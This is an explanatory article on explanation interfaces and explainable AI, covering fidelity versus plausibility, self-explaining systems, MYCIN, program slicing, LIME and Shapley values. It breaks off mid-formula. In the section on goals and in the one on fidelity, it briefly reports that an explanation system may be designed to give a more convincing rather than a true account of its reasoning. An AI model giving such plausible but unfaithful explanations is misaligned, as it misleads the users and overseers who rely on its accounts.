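# Explanation interfaces: how engineers, authorities and users find out why a complex system behaved as it did

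## What is an explanation interface, and who needs one?

An explanation interface is the part of a system that people use to find out why it behaved as it did. It may be a symbol on a dashboard, a log viewer, a heat map over a medical scan or a chat window that takes follow-up questions. Researchers built early ones around 1980 for expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Interest revived when people began using machine learning systems that even their makers could not understand, and the resulting research field is called explainable AI, or XAI. The need for explanations extends beyond AI to any software that makes decisions affecting people, including software in cars and factories.

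A driver asks a car's navigation system for the quickest way home. Partway along, the system plans a route that leaves the motorway at one exit and rejoins it at the next, using a slower road in between. It does this because it has received a report of an accident on the bypassed stretch over the Traffic Message Channel, a service that broadcasts traffic reports to cars. The driver does not know this, so the detour looks like a mistake. An engineer can understand it by reading the message log, but the entries are too verbose and low-level for an ordinary driver, for whom a symbol on the map at the site of the accident might be enough. The example comes from *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, which reports on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. Cyber-physical systems are those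 in which software controls physical processes.

### Explanations and target groups

A working group at the seminar built its definition around this case. An explanation is a representation of information. It explains a matter to a target group if any representative member of the group comes to understand the matter by processing the representation. The matter, which philosophers call the explanandum, is always some aspect of the system, such as an event, a decision or a way of reaching a goal. Because the definition only requires representative members to understand, the accident symbol still counts as an explanation for drivers even if one driver cannot read maps.

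The log and the symbol both carry the relevant information, that there is an accident on the otherwise quicker route, but they represent it differently. In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, two members of the group, Bohlender and Köhl (2019), distinguish representations, which can be false, from information, which cannot, because it depends causally on the thing it is about. If the streets were connected differently, a properly made road map would be different too. A made-up story is a false representation because it lacks the relevant information behind it. Explaining therefore has two stages, and either can go wrong on its own. Someone or something first has to get the information out of the system, for instance by monitoring it, and then has to put it into a form that the target group can process.

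Bohlender and Köhl admit that their definition shifts the difficulty to the word "understand", but they insist that a feeling of having understood is not enough. One could test understanding by checking whether an engineer can find and repair a bug after reading an explanation of it. This test can mislead, since an engineer who receives the finished repair can apply it without understanding anything. An explanation that a person can follow in an afternoon may also be no use to someone who has only seconds.

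The same group calls a system explainable, for a given target group and subject, if there is some means of producing such an explanation. The means may be the system itself (which is then "self-explainable"), another system, or a person. A printed manual counts when the question is what the system can do. A system is therefore explainable only to certain people and in certain respects.

Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) took this up in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* because people who demand explainability often don't make clear what they want. They treat explainability as a quality that engineers can specify and verify, like speed or security, and their long-term aim is a standard way to certify it. Their definition adds the context in which the reader processes the explanation. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compare this definition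 with three later ones and propose changes. They separate the system that explains from the system it explains. For example, a smart coffee machine rejects an order because it is cleaning itself, and the customer later learns the reason from a phone app. They would also require correctness, so that information would count as an explanation only if it were provably correct and measurably added to understanding.

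It is reasonable to ask for proof when engineers have a design model of the coffee machine and can derive the explanation from it, though Leue and colleagues concede that models of a system's surroundings always involve some idealisation. A neural network has no such design because its parts emerge from optimisation across billions of parameters, so strictly requiring proof would rule out nearly everything people now call an explanation of one. The looser 2019 definition is more practical for comparing explanations of both kinds of system, and their accuracy can be assessed separately.

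### The interface and the system behind it

AI research has its own version of the two stages. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised its explainable-AI programme around an explainable model and an explanation interface. In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz define an explanation user interface as all the outputs of an explainable-AI system with which a user can interact directly. By that definition, the accident symbol is part of the interface, as would be a button that opens further details. The explanation system is the machinery that records, computes, stores and delivers explanations. It includes the radio receiver, the message log and the code that picks the relevant message out of the log.

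*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) separates the interface from the machinery behind it because they pose different design problems. The first is how people read explanations and act on them, and the second is how engineers produce explanations and keep them working as models and data change. But the interface can offer only what the machinery supports. If a navigation system lets the driver tap the map and ask what would have happened on the motorway, it needs the traffic reports as they stood when it chose the route, and some way to run the planner again.

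That tap would turn what the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman calls an explanatory interface, which gives a single explanation, into an exploratory one, which lets users probe the system's behaviour themselves. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) reviewed 146 papers in *Explanation User Interfaces* and complain that designers of AI systems often treat presentation as a secondary concern, which leaves end users with systems of little use to them.

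### What people ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, sorted explanations by the questions they answer. They built on questions that Lim and Dey had collected from users of context-aware applications (software that adapts to its surroundings). They then used the resulting list in interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM. Six of their nine categories of question concern how the system reaches its outputs. The table applies them to the detour.

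| Question | Asked of the navigation system | What an answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| How? | How does it choose routes? | The logic of the system in general |
| Why? | Why did it send me off at this exit? | What contributed to this one output |
| Why not? | Why did it not keep me on the motorway? | What stood between this case and the expected output |
| What if? | What if I set off an hour later? | The output under changed inputs |
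| How to be that? | What would have to change for it to keep me on the motorway? | The changes, usually the smallest, that lead to another output |
| How to still be this? | How far could the delay shrink before it dropped the detour? | The changes, usually the largest, that leave the output as it is |

The remaining three categories cover the training data, the output and the system's performance. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), people tend to ask "why not" when an output surprises them, and "how to be that" when they want a different result, as a rejected loan applicant would.

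A global explanation describes how a system behaves in general, while a local explanation describes why a single output or event occurred. The driver wants a local explanation of one route on one evening. An engineer who suspects that the planner overreacts to accident reports needs a global explanation. Explaining this detour will not settle the engineer's question, because the same kind of report may have little effect on another route.

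"Why" and "why not" questions are more alike than the table suggests. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences. One of his main findings is that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In one of his examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened a door and is told that she felt hot. That answer works if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because feeling hot would explain that equally well.

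A contrastive question is often easier for an interface to answer than a plain one, since the answer needs only the difference between fact and foil. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, the program can point to the six legs without mentioning wings or eyes. If the foil is a fly, the legs no longer help, since flies also have six. But people often leave the foil unspoken, so the interface has to ask for it or guess. The driver's foil, staying on the motorway, is easy to guess because anyone would have expected it.

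The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose dissent Miller reports, hold that some why-questions have no foil. These ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity, and call for an unbroken chain of causes. An engineer who reconstructs a failure step by step may well want such a chain too. For lay users, Miller's view is the better guide. He found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and instead expect someone to select one or two causes for them. In his terms, showing a person a causal chain is causal attribution and not yet an explanation, which fits the case of the driver with the message log.

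### Who asks

Greenyer and colleagues name engineers, users, insurers, lawyers and auditors among those who struggle to understand such systems. Most of them fall into one of three groups, each of which uses explanations differently.

To find faults, engineers ask what caused a failure and how to reproduce it. They need deep access to the system, including raw logs. If the planner used the accident report even though it was a day old, engineers could see this from the timestamp in the log, but not from the symbol on the map.

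Authorities approve systems before people use them, or assign responsibility after something goes wrong. Their legal powers and duties vary, but they commonly rely on records that others made. Labarta and colleagues point out that an auditor may need to find out which version of a model, with which data and settings, produced a particular explanation. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the explanation on file came from the system under review.

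End users have to decide, often immediately, whether to rely on the system. The driver can take the exit or ignore it. Some users also want to correct the system's mistakes, and *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, starts from the premise that users need some understanding of the system to do this. Developers of explanations often describe their aim as trust, but trusting the system is not always the right decision. A driver who learns that the accident report is a day old should trust the detour less.

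The people who commission an interface may have their own aims. Chromik and Butz cite a list of seven goals for explanations, including transparency and persuasiveness, with a warning that the goals may conflict. According to Miller, for instance, if the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true one.

### Fidelity, completeness, plausibility and usability

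Four terms help to keep these matters apart.

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the behaviour. The accident symbol has high fidelity if the accident report did change the route. If the planner instead left the motorway to avoid a toll, the symbol has low fidelity, even if there really was an accident at that spot. Papers also call this quality faithfulness, correctness, soundness or descriptive accuracy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for treating fidelity as a matter of degree, because an explanation only approximates the process it describes and perfect fidelity is therefore an unrealistic standard. Measuring the degree of fidelity is a separate and difficult problem.

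Completeness is how fully an explanation covers the causes of the behaviour. The symbol shows the accident but leaves out the expected delay, the speed limit on the side road and the deciding comparison of travel times, so it can be accurate but still far from complete.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is true of the system. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then supplies reasons for another model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right but may not describe how the model decided. They think an explanation with high plausibility and low fidelity may be the worst case where the law is involved. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Fluent language models have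 made the distinction between plausibility and fidelity more pressing, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still relies on it.

Usability is how well the target group can understand an explanation and act on it in the time they have. A driver approaching the exit has a few seconds and can only glance at the screen, so they can use a map symbol but not a page of log entries.

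Fidelity and usability are in tension. The log is the fullest record of the traffic reports that reached the car, but the driver can't use it. The driver can use the symbol because it leaves nearly everything out, but may think the motorway is closed when the planner only found the side road to be two minutes quicker. Labarta and colleagues cite evidence that too much detail or an overly complex display can overload people, and that oversimplified explanations can erode their trust.

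## How is an explanation interface built into a system?

In *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019) divide the work behind an explanation interface into four stages: monitor, analyse, build and explain (MAB-EX). They adapted this from MAPE (monitor, analyse, plan, execute), IBM's control loop for systems that adjust themselves. A MAB-EX system builds and delivers an explanation instead of planning and carrying out a change. Developers can add the four stages as a layer on top of an existing system.

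### One event through the four stages

The worked example is a driver-assistance system at roadworks that narrow a street. Approaching cars register with an obstacle controller, which tells each one to pass or stop. It tells one driver to stop, although the roadworks are in the opposite lane and the road ahead looks clear. The driver may not yet see the car coming through the narrow section from the other side. An emergency vehicle has also registered there and has priority.

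While monitoring, the system records which lane the car is in and the controller's response. Engineers have to decide beforehand which signals matter, because later stages can use only what the system recorded. In a larger system, they might also record the car's speed, the driver's questions and the explanations already given.

In the analysis stage, the system decides whether anyone needs an explanation. In the roadworks case, one rule is enough: explain whenever the controller orders a car in this lane to stop. More generally, the system explains when a person asks or when it detects unusual behaviour in itself, such as irregular sensor readings or contradictory commands. Detection requires a model of what is normal. Such a detector could easily miss the roadworks case, because the controller routinely stops cars and only the driver finds it strange.

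To build an explanation, the system needs what Blumreiter and colleagues call an explanation model, which captures causal links between events and the system's reactions. They sketch two kinds. One is a tree with the event "vehicle stops" at its root and possible reasons on its branches. Each reason has a condition that software can check and a sentence to show if the condition holds. Lower branches give more detail. Engineers can write a tree with little or no change to the system, but they have to foresee every event it will cover. A tree describes particular states, so it can't be used to answer questions about the future. If a condition holds, the reason is plausible, but the controller may still have acted for a different reason.

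The alternative is a set of executable rules, each with its own explanatory sentence. One rule makes the controller refuse entry while cars are passing in the opposite direction, and another does so while a priority vehicle is waiting. Both apply to the stopped car, so the system joins their sentences. If the driver asks why a priority vehicle is registered, the software goes back through past states to when the emergency vehicle signed in. Running the rules forward could show when the driver will be allowed to pass.

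Engineers can also use these rules as the controller's actual program. This makes explanations much more faithful, because they come from the same rules that determined the decision. A separate explanation model can become inaccurate if someone changes the system without updating the model. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) describes an intermediate approach, a process for extracting explanation models from specifications written as timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks.

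The build stage produces a result in an intermediate format. To explain it, the system uses a recipient model, which describes the format and level of detail that suit a target group or individual. The roadworks driver gets a sentence of plain text, while an engineer might get the states and conditions behind it.

Blumreiter and colleagues add a learning component that updates both models. For example, a self-driving car might make an emergency manoeuvre in sudden extreme weather that its explanation model does not cover. The car could not explain the manoeuvre immediately, but it might be able to after experts or a learning algorithm had extended the model. A system may therefore have no immediate explanation for the events that most need one.

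### Self-explaining systems that run

The 2019 framework was largely a proposal. Its first demonstration relied on hand-made explanations, according to *SmartEx* (Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues, 2024). Sadeghi and colleagues built a working explanation layer for Home Assistant, a popular home-automation program, and tested it in their own laboratory. In their test scenario, a television in an office kitchen keeps muting itself because an employee, Bob, once wrote a rule that mutes it during meetings in nearby rooms.

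When someone asks why the television was muted, SmartEx first picks out every rule that could have muted it. It then searches the log backwards for the one whose conditions were met and whose other actions happened at the same moment. This works only if no two rules are duplicates or in conflict, which is a strong assumption for an office where several people write rules.

SmartEx then chooses one of four versions of the explanation, based on what the person is doing, how often they have encountered the same puzzling behaviour, how technical they are and their role. It tells Bob that a meeting is going on and the television is playing, which is enough because he knows the rule. His colleague Alice also gets the text of the rule and Bob's name. Dana, a visitor, learns only that Bob set up a rule and that it has just fired. All three explanations are accurate, but Dana's is far less complete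 because SmartEx limits what it shows guests.

*Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) describes a plug-in for SmartEx that answers contrastive questions. Users request an explanation by scanning a tag on the device or filling in a form. Laboratory tests show that the software can produce the intended sentences, but not whether those sentences help people. *V-SHiNE* (2026) is a virtual smart home designed partly to let researchers test this. The first study there compared context-aware explanations with fixed ones and had 159 participants, but its full results are still under review.

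*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews research on systems that explain their own behaviour while running. Of the 105 papers reviewed, 24 qualified, and most of those were conceptual. The paper ranks such systems from level 0, with no explanation, to level 5, where a system can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant group. A level 2 system detects on its own when its behaviour needs explaining, and no system built so far goes beyond that level. One level 2 system is a model car with a neural network that detects anomalies in the car's behaviour and matches them to known causes.

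The levels are a rough guide, because a system can gain the abilities in a different order. SmartEx, for example, tailors explanations to different people, which is a level 3 ability. But it answers when someone asks, and Beyer and colleagues place systems that explain only on request no higher than level 1.

### The machinery behind an interactive interface

MAB-EX describes how a system produces an explanation. An interactive interface also has to serve many requests from several people while the underlying model changes. X-SYS, a 2026 reference architecture by Labarta and colleagues, is a general plan for building such interfaces for AI systems from five components. Explanation interface services draw the display and turn clicks into requests. Explanation services compute the answers using model services, which run the AI model and give access to its internal values. Data services store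 inputs, results and their versions. Orchestration and governance carries requests between the other four components, caches frequently used results, checks permissions and maintains the audit log.

Labarta and colleagues designed the architecture around four qualities:

- scalability, so that the same system can serve one developer or a large audit;
- traceability, so that people can reconstruct how an explanation came about;
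- adaptability, so that developers can add new methods without rebuilding everything;
- responsiveness, so that users do not lose their thread while waiting.

The table lists example user actions and the capability each one requires, drawn from Labarta and colleagues. It adds a problem that can arise if the capability is missing.

| What the user does | What the system needs | What can go wrong without it |
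|---|---|---|
| Asks a what-if question | Fast recomputation or approximation, and a check on which changes are allowed | The answer comes too late or describes an impossible case |
| Compares two model versions | Saved copies of models and data, with stable identifiers | A change in the data looks like a change in the model |
| Moves from summary to detail | Data that keep the same meaning at every level | The summary and the detail contradict each other |
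| Switches from an image to text | A consistent mapping between the two | The two displays describe different things |
| Returns to an earlier finding | A log of interactions and saved states | The user cannot find it again or show it to anyone |

Responsiveness has the clearest target. Labarta and colleagues cite human-computer interaction research showing that a system has to respond within about one second to avoid interrupting a user's train of thought. Some methods of computing explanations take orders of magnitude longer than others, so an interface that runs a slow one after every click will exceed the limit. Developers can avoid this by computing some results in advance if they can predict what users will ask for.

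SemanticLens, which Labarta and colleagues present as an implementation of X-SYS, is a tool for inspecting models that process images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software prepares for searches before anyone opens the interface. For each neuron, it collects the image patches that activate the neuron most strongly; 30 per neuron were enough in the paper's main experiments. A second model, which can compare pictures with words, turns these patches into a single list of numbers that represents the neuron's meaning. When a user types "watermark", the system only has to convert that word into numbers and find the neurons with the most similar lists.

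What-if questions are harder to prepare for, because users can change any combination of neurons by any amount. SemanticLens lets them scale a neuron's activation *a* to *a*(1 + *m*), where *m* runs from −1, which switches the neuron off, to 1, which doubles its activation. The model then has to run again on the same image.

In one example, a skin-cancer model misclassified a picture of a melanoma after someone added the word "regular" to it. SemanticLens showed that a component responding to text had contributed most to this output. When the user switched the component off, the model again predicted melanoma. This let the user test the suspected cause directly, which a static heat map would not have allowed.

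Results computed in advance go out of date when the model changes, so the system has to record which version of the model they belong to. Every search request in SemanticLens specifies the model under inspection and the model used to interpret the query, which prevents a search from mixing up two models. An auditor who wants to reproduce an explanation months later also needs to know the user, the time and the version of the data. The search request has no fields for these, so other records would have to supply them.

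Not everyone should have access to the same records. Developers need the model's internal values and auditors need the version records and the log of requests, while end users usually need only a selected explanation. In X-SYS, each group can have its own interface to the same underlying system, and the governance component checks what each person may see. SmartEx restricts information on a small scale by giving Dana less than Alice. SemanticLens does not yet demonstrate such restrictions, since its only governance is the message formats between its parts. Labarta and colleagues list closer integration with access control and audit logging as future work.

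SemanticLens is a working tool, and Fraunhofer HHI, the German research institute that developed it, offers a public demonstration. It is weaker evidence for X-SYS as a general plan, because experience with SemanticLens helped shape the architecture, so a good fit was expected. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that they have only one implementation and have not shown that the plan helps designers. They also have not systematically measured the four qualities under realistic load, so the one-second limit remains a design goal.

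### Writing explainability into a specification

Engineers are more likely to build these capabilities if a project's requirements demand them. The 2026 taxonomy by Leue and colleagues divides explainability into nine requirements. The system must have a way to produce an explanation, and the explanation must contribute to the target group's understanding. The group must be able to take in the explanation's presentation and interpret its content. The explanation must also follow from provably correct models and measurably help. The other three requirements are worded as "should". The system should be able to vary an explanation's timing and its scope (local or global), and engineers should be able to model the user, the context, the system and the explanation itself.

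The distinction between "must" and "should" is not quite consistent. If an explanation must follow from correct models, those models are required too. Leue and colleagues show this dependency in their own diagram of how the requirements connect.

Leue and colleagues try out the taxonomy on two invented traffic cases. In the first, a traffic management system tells Alice, a passenger in a self-driving car, about a change of route before she notices the roadworks that caused it. In the second, Bob, who is driving an emergency vehicle, asks the same system for a safe way through a busy junction and receives a route on his navigation screen, with live images so that he can verify it. The cases support the requirements on timing and presentation, since one fixed message could not have served both people. Two invented cases cannot show that the list is complete, and Leue and colleagues do not claim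 that it is.

A requirement becomes testable when it has a measure and a threshold. For the roadworks, a specification might require that a reason appear within two seconds of the order to stop, that the reason match the rule that fired, and that nine out of ten test drivers can then say what they are waiting for. Engineers could check the delay with a timer and the match by replaying the log, but they would need a user study to check whether drivers understand. The taxonomy has no thresholds or test procedures. Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations either, so for now each project has to choose its own.

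### How researchers design and evaluate these interfaces

The 2025 review by Cappuccio and colleagues covers 146 papers. Health was the most common field, with 38 papers, followed by finance and economics with 20. The intended users were domain experts such as doctors in 48 papers and non-experts in 38, while 21 did not specify their users. Designers mostly used pictures (76 papers) and text (50). The most common explanations were scores for how much each input mattered.

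Cappuccio and colleagues counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones. Their count probably overstates how common interactive interfaces are, because their search terms included "interface" and words beginning with "interact". It also doesn't measure whether interaction improves understanding.

The review included only papers with a user study, and controlled experiments were the most common type, with 53. The measures were often subjective. Researchers assessed trust in 33 papers, understandability in 30 and satisfaction in 20, but task performance in only 14 and transparency in 8. Trust ratings don't measure whether an explanation is true, and fidelity is not among the 14 most frequent measures, though some researchers may have checked it separately with technical tests.

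Many papers also offer design advice. They commonly recommend using language that suits the reader, letting people explore alternatives, showing how confident the model is, and giving a summary with details available on request. Cappuccio and colleagues warn that solutions that seem effective to developers often do not suit end users. Yet they found only four papers that used focus groups, and they consider the scarcity of joint design with users a problem for the field.

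Cappuccio and colleagues turned the advice into HERMES, a website where designers can filter guidelines by criteria such as application domain, type of user and AI model. In their example, a team is adding explanations to a neural network that helps doctors detect cervical cancer in MRI scans. HERMES suggests eight of the ten kinds of explanation named in the review, so the team still has to do most of the choosing. Cappuccio and colleagues say that many of the guidelines are still too general for specialised uses, and they have not yet tested the site with designers.

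## How does software work out why it did something?

An explanation system has to compute a reason before an interface can show it. Some methods find the reason in a record of the steps the program took. Others ignore the steps and compare the program's output with its outputs for other inputs. Engineers use these comparisons when readers couldn't make sense of the steps, as with a neural network, but the resulting explanation reflects how the program actually ran less closely.

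Even for a simple rule, the explanation depends on the method used. A car's software brakes if its sensors detect an obstacle and either the speed is high or the road is wet. On one drive, all three conditions hold and the car brakes. Depending on the method, the explanation is the obstacle alone, the obstacle and the speed, or all three conditions, weighted unequally.

### Tracing rules

MYCIN was an expert system that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules from medical experts, each with a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked up the rules with conclusions relevant to that goal and checked their conditions, either by trying further rules or by asking the doctor.

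A doctor using MYCIN could reply to any of its questions with the command WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that this will help to determine the category of the organism, and prints the rule it is trying. Three of the rule's conditions already hold, including that the organism is rod-shaped. If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level, to the reason for determining the category, which is to identify the organism. The command HOW, typed with the number of an established fact, moves down a level and brings up the rule that established it, or the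 reply "You said so" if the doctor supplied the fact.

MYCIN found these answers in a history tree that it built during the consultation. Each node represented a goal and recorded the questions asked, the rules tried and, for each rule that failed, the condition that stopped it. MYCIN climbed the tree to answer WHY and descended it to answer HOW. It could also use the recorded failures to answer some "why not" questions, by showing what had blocked the rules that would have led to the other conclusion. The developers built every rule from about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the software could translate any rule into a sentence without anyone having to write an explanation for it.

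The commands grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the work, MYCIN's developer Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp. The team then realised that doctors would find the rule useful if it appeared in English.

Suppose the braking software had one rule for obstacles at high speed and another for obstacles on wet roads, and both applied. MYCIN generally tried every relevant rule, so a trace from a similar program would list both. A program that stops at the first rule to fire would record only that rule, so its trace would give either the speed or the wet road as a reason, depending on which rule came first.

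Rule tracing is still in use, for example in SmartEx, the explanation layer for smart homes. Its plug-in for contrastive questions also has to guess what the user expected to happen instead. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* describes how the software scores the other rules on up to four factors: how many conditions they share with the rule that fired, whether the user wrote them, how often they fire and how often the system has explained them before. The software treats the outcome of the rule with the best overall score as the one the user expected. It then fills in a template of the form "this happened instead of that, because these conditions held", and a language model corrects the grammar. The template includes all the conditions of the rule that fired, even any that the expected rule shares, so part of the answer may not help explain why one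 outcome occurred instead of the other.

### What a trace leaves out

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the rule leaves out the medical reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth. MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule, but not why anyone should follow it. It also couldn't justify the order of its questions, which often depended only on the order in which people had entered the rules. These gaps became obvious when Clancey tried to use the rules to teach medical students.

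Swartout (1983) concluded in *XPLAIN* that a trace shows what a program did but not what justifies it. A cook can follow a recipe and bake a cake without knowing why the baking powder is there. Similarly, an expert system can run correctly without containing the subject knowledge its programmers used to write it, so a trace cannot recover that knowledge.

Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked aloud how it calculated a figure, why it recommended a temporary reduction in the dose and what its questions meant. The program could translate its code into English, which was enough for the "how" questions. It produced lines such as "I set the factor of reduction due to myxedema to 0.67" (myxedema is a thyroid condition). This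 describes the operation accurately, but a reader could barely tell from it that the program was about to lower the dose. Record-keeping steps took up as much space in the translation as medical ones.

Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, software that writes the advice program and records its reasoning as it does so. XPLAIN starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it down into increasingly specific steps. It draws on a model of causes and effects in the body and on general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug to a patient with a condition that worsens its harmful effects. If a doctor asks why the finished program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN looks up how it derived that step. It explains that low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous arrhythmia, so the program lowers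 the dose when potassium is low.

XPLAIN did not address the users' confusion about what the program's questions meant. Its justifications also depend on the medical model that people give it, and an error in that model would produce a wrong but well-argued explanation. For the car, a comparable system could justify the braking rule in general by explaining that cars need more distance to stop at high speed or on wet roads. An engineer would still need the trace to find out what happened on a particular drive.

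### Working back through the code

Most software does not consist of rules that a person can read one at a time. Program slicing extends the search for reasons to ordinary code. It starts from a value, often a wrong one, and works back to the steps that influenced it. The computer scientist Mark Weiser introduced it in the early 1980s, having noticed that programmers do something similar when they debug. The braking software might look like this:

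```
 1  obstacle = obstacle_detected()
 2  fast = speed_is_high()
 3  wet = road_is_wet()
 4  brake = False
 5  if obstacle:
 6      if fast:
 7          brake = True
 8      elif wet:
 9          brake = True
10  apply(brake)
```

A slicer follows two kinds of link between lines. A line has a data dependence on an earlier line if it uses a value that line set, and a control dependence on a test if the test decides whether it runs. A static slice follows every link that could matter on some run. For the value of `brake` at line 10, it contains all nine lines above. A dynamic slice contains only the lines that affected the value on one run. *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Agrawal and Horgan, 1990) compares several ways of computing dynamic slices.

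When all three conditions hold, `brake` gets its final value at line 7. That line ran because of the tests at lines 5 and 6, which used the values from lines 1 and 2. The dynamic slice therefore consists of lines 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. Line 3 also ran, but the program never used its result, because it checks the road only when the speed is low. The slice includes the obstacle and the speed but not the wet road. A dynamic slice follows the execution, so it also reflects arbitrary details such as the order of the tests. If the programmer had tested for a wet road first, the slice would include the road and not the speed, even though the two programs brake in the same situations.

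Loops make slicing harder, because the same line can run many times and depend on different lines each time. Agrawal and Horgan's most precise method gives every execution of a line its own node in a graph of dependencies. The graph grows with the length of the run, so they also describe a reduced version whose size depends on the number of distinct slices.

A dynamic slice can also miss the reason something did not happen. Suppose the car is going fast on a dry road towards an obstacle, but a faulty sensor reports a low speed, so the car does not brake. `brake` still has the value from line 4, which depends on nothing else, so the slice contains only line 4. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues, 2021) explains the remedy, called a relevant slice, which adds tests that could have changed the value if they had come out differently. Here it would add the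 tests at lines 6 and 8, the test at line 5 that led to them, and the three sensor readings. An engineer could then find the faulty reading.

Soremekun and colleagues measured how much code a programmer would have to examine to reach known faults when using a simplified form of dynamic slicing. They used 457 bugs from 46 C programs. For programs with a single fault, following the slice meant examining 21% of the code on average. The best rival method, which ranks lines by how strongly their execution correlates with failure, required 26%, although it did better than slicing on programs with several faults. Checking up to five of the top-ranked lines before switching to the slice reduced the share to 15%. These figures apply only if programmers recognise a faulty line when they reach it. Testing whether slices help real programmers requires experiments, such as those with the Whyline, a debugger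 that answers "why" and "why not" questions.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

Slicing is of little use for a neural network, because nearly all of its arithmetic can affect the output. A slice would contain millions of multiplications. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) instead treats the network as a black box and fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates it near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input *x* as:

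ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here *f* is the complex model and G is a family of simple ones, such as linear models. The loss L measures how badly a simple model *g* imitates *f*, and πₓ gives more weight to cases that resemble *x*. The penalty Ω rises with the complexity of *g*, for instance with the number of inputs it uses, to keep the explanation short enough for people to read. The argmin is the simple model with the lowest total of loss and penalty.

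To find that model, LIME makes variations of the input by removing random parts of it, such as words from a text or patches from a picture. It runs the complex model on each variation and then fits a linear model to the results. The loss is the weighted sum of squared errors:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

Each *z* is one variation, and *z*′ is a simplified description that lists which parts are present in it. The weights of the fitted model are the explanation.

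The braking rule has eight possible cases, so the software can try them all. If all eight count equally, the best linear model has a weight of 0.75 for the obstacle and 0.25 each for speed and wetness, with a constant of −0.25. Its R², the share of the variation in the output that it accounts for, is 11/15, or about 73%. A weighted sum cannot reproduce the rule exactly. The model's largest error is when there is an obstacle but the car is slow and the road is dry, where it gives 0.5 instead of 0, the output for not braking.

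LIME would give more weight to the cases nearest the real event. If each condition that differs from the event divides a case's weight by four, the obstacle's score rises to 0.96, the other two fall to 0.16, and R² rises to about 87%. So the scores depend on how wide a neighbourhood the developer chooses, as well as on the software being explained. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that when there are too many cases to try them all, the scores also depend on which variations the software samples.

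Even an approximate surrogate can reveal serious problems. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right about 94% of posts it had not seen before, but an explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy score did not reveal that the model had learned a quirk of the data.

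Ribeiro and colleagues also describe what LIME cannot explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", removing patches will not reveal this, because the tone is spread over the whole picture. A model may also be so irregular, even close to the input, that no linear surrogate fits it. The researchers suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing users the result. LIME can also be too slow for an interface that has to respond within a second. In 2016, it took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image classifier.

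### Dividing responsibility among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the difference between the actual output and the output for a baseline, a case chosen for comparison. The simplest baseline for the car is a drive with none of the three conditions.

To compute the values, one adds the conditions one at a time and gives the credit to the condition that makes the car brake. There are six possible orders. The obstacle gets the credit in the four where it comes second or third. If it comes first, the car brakes when the next condition arrives, which is the speed in one order and the wet road in the other. Averaged over all six, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the obstacle and 1/6 each for speed and wetness. In general, the value of an input *i* is:

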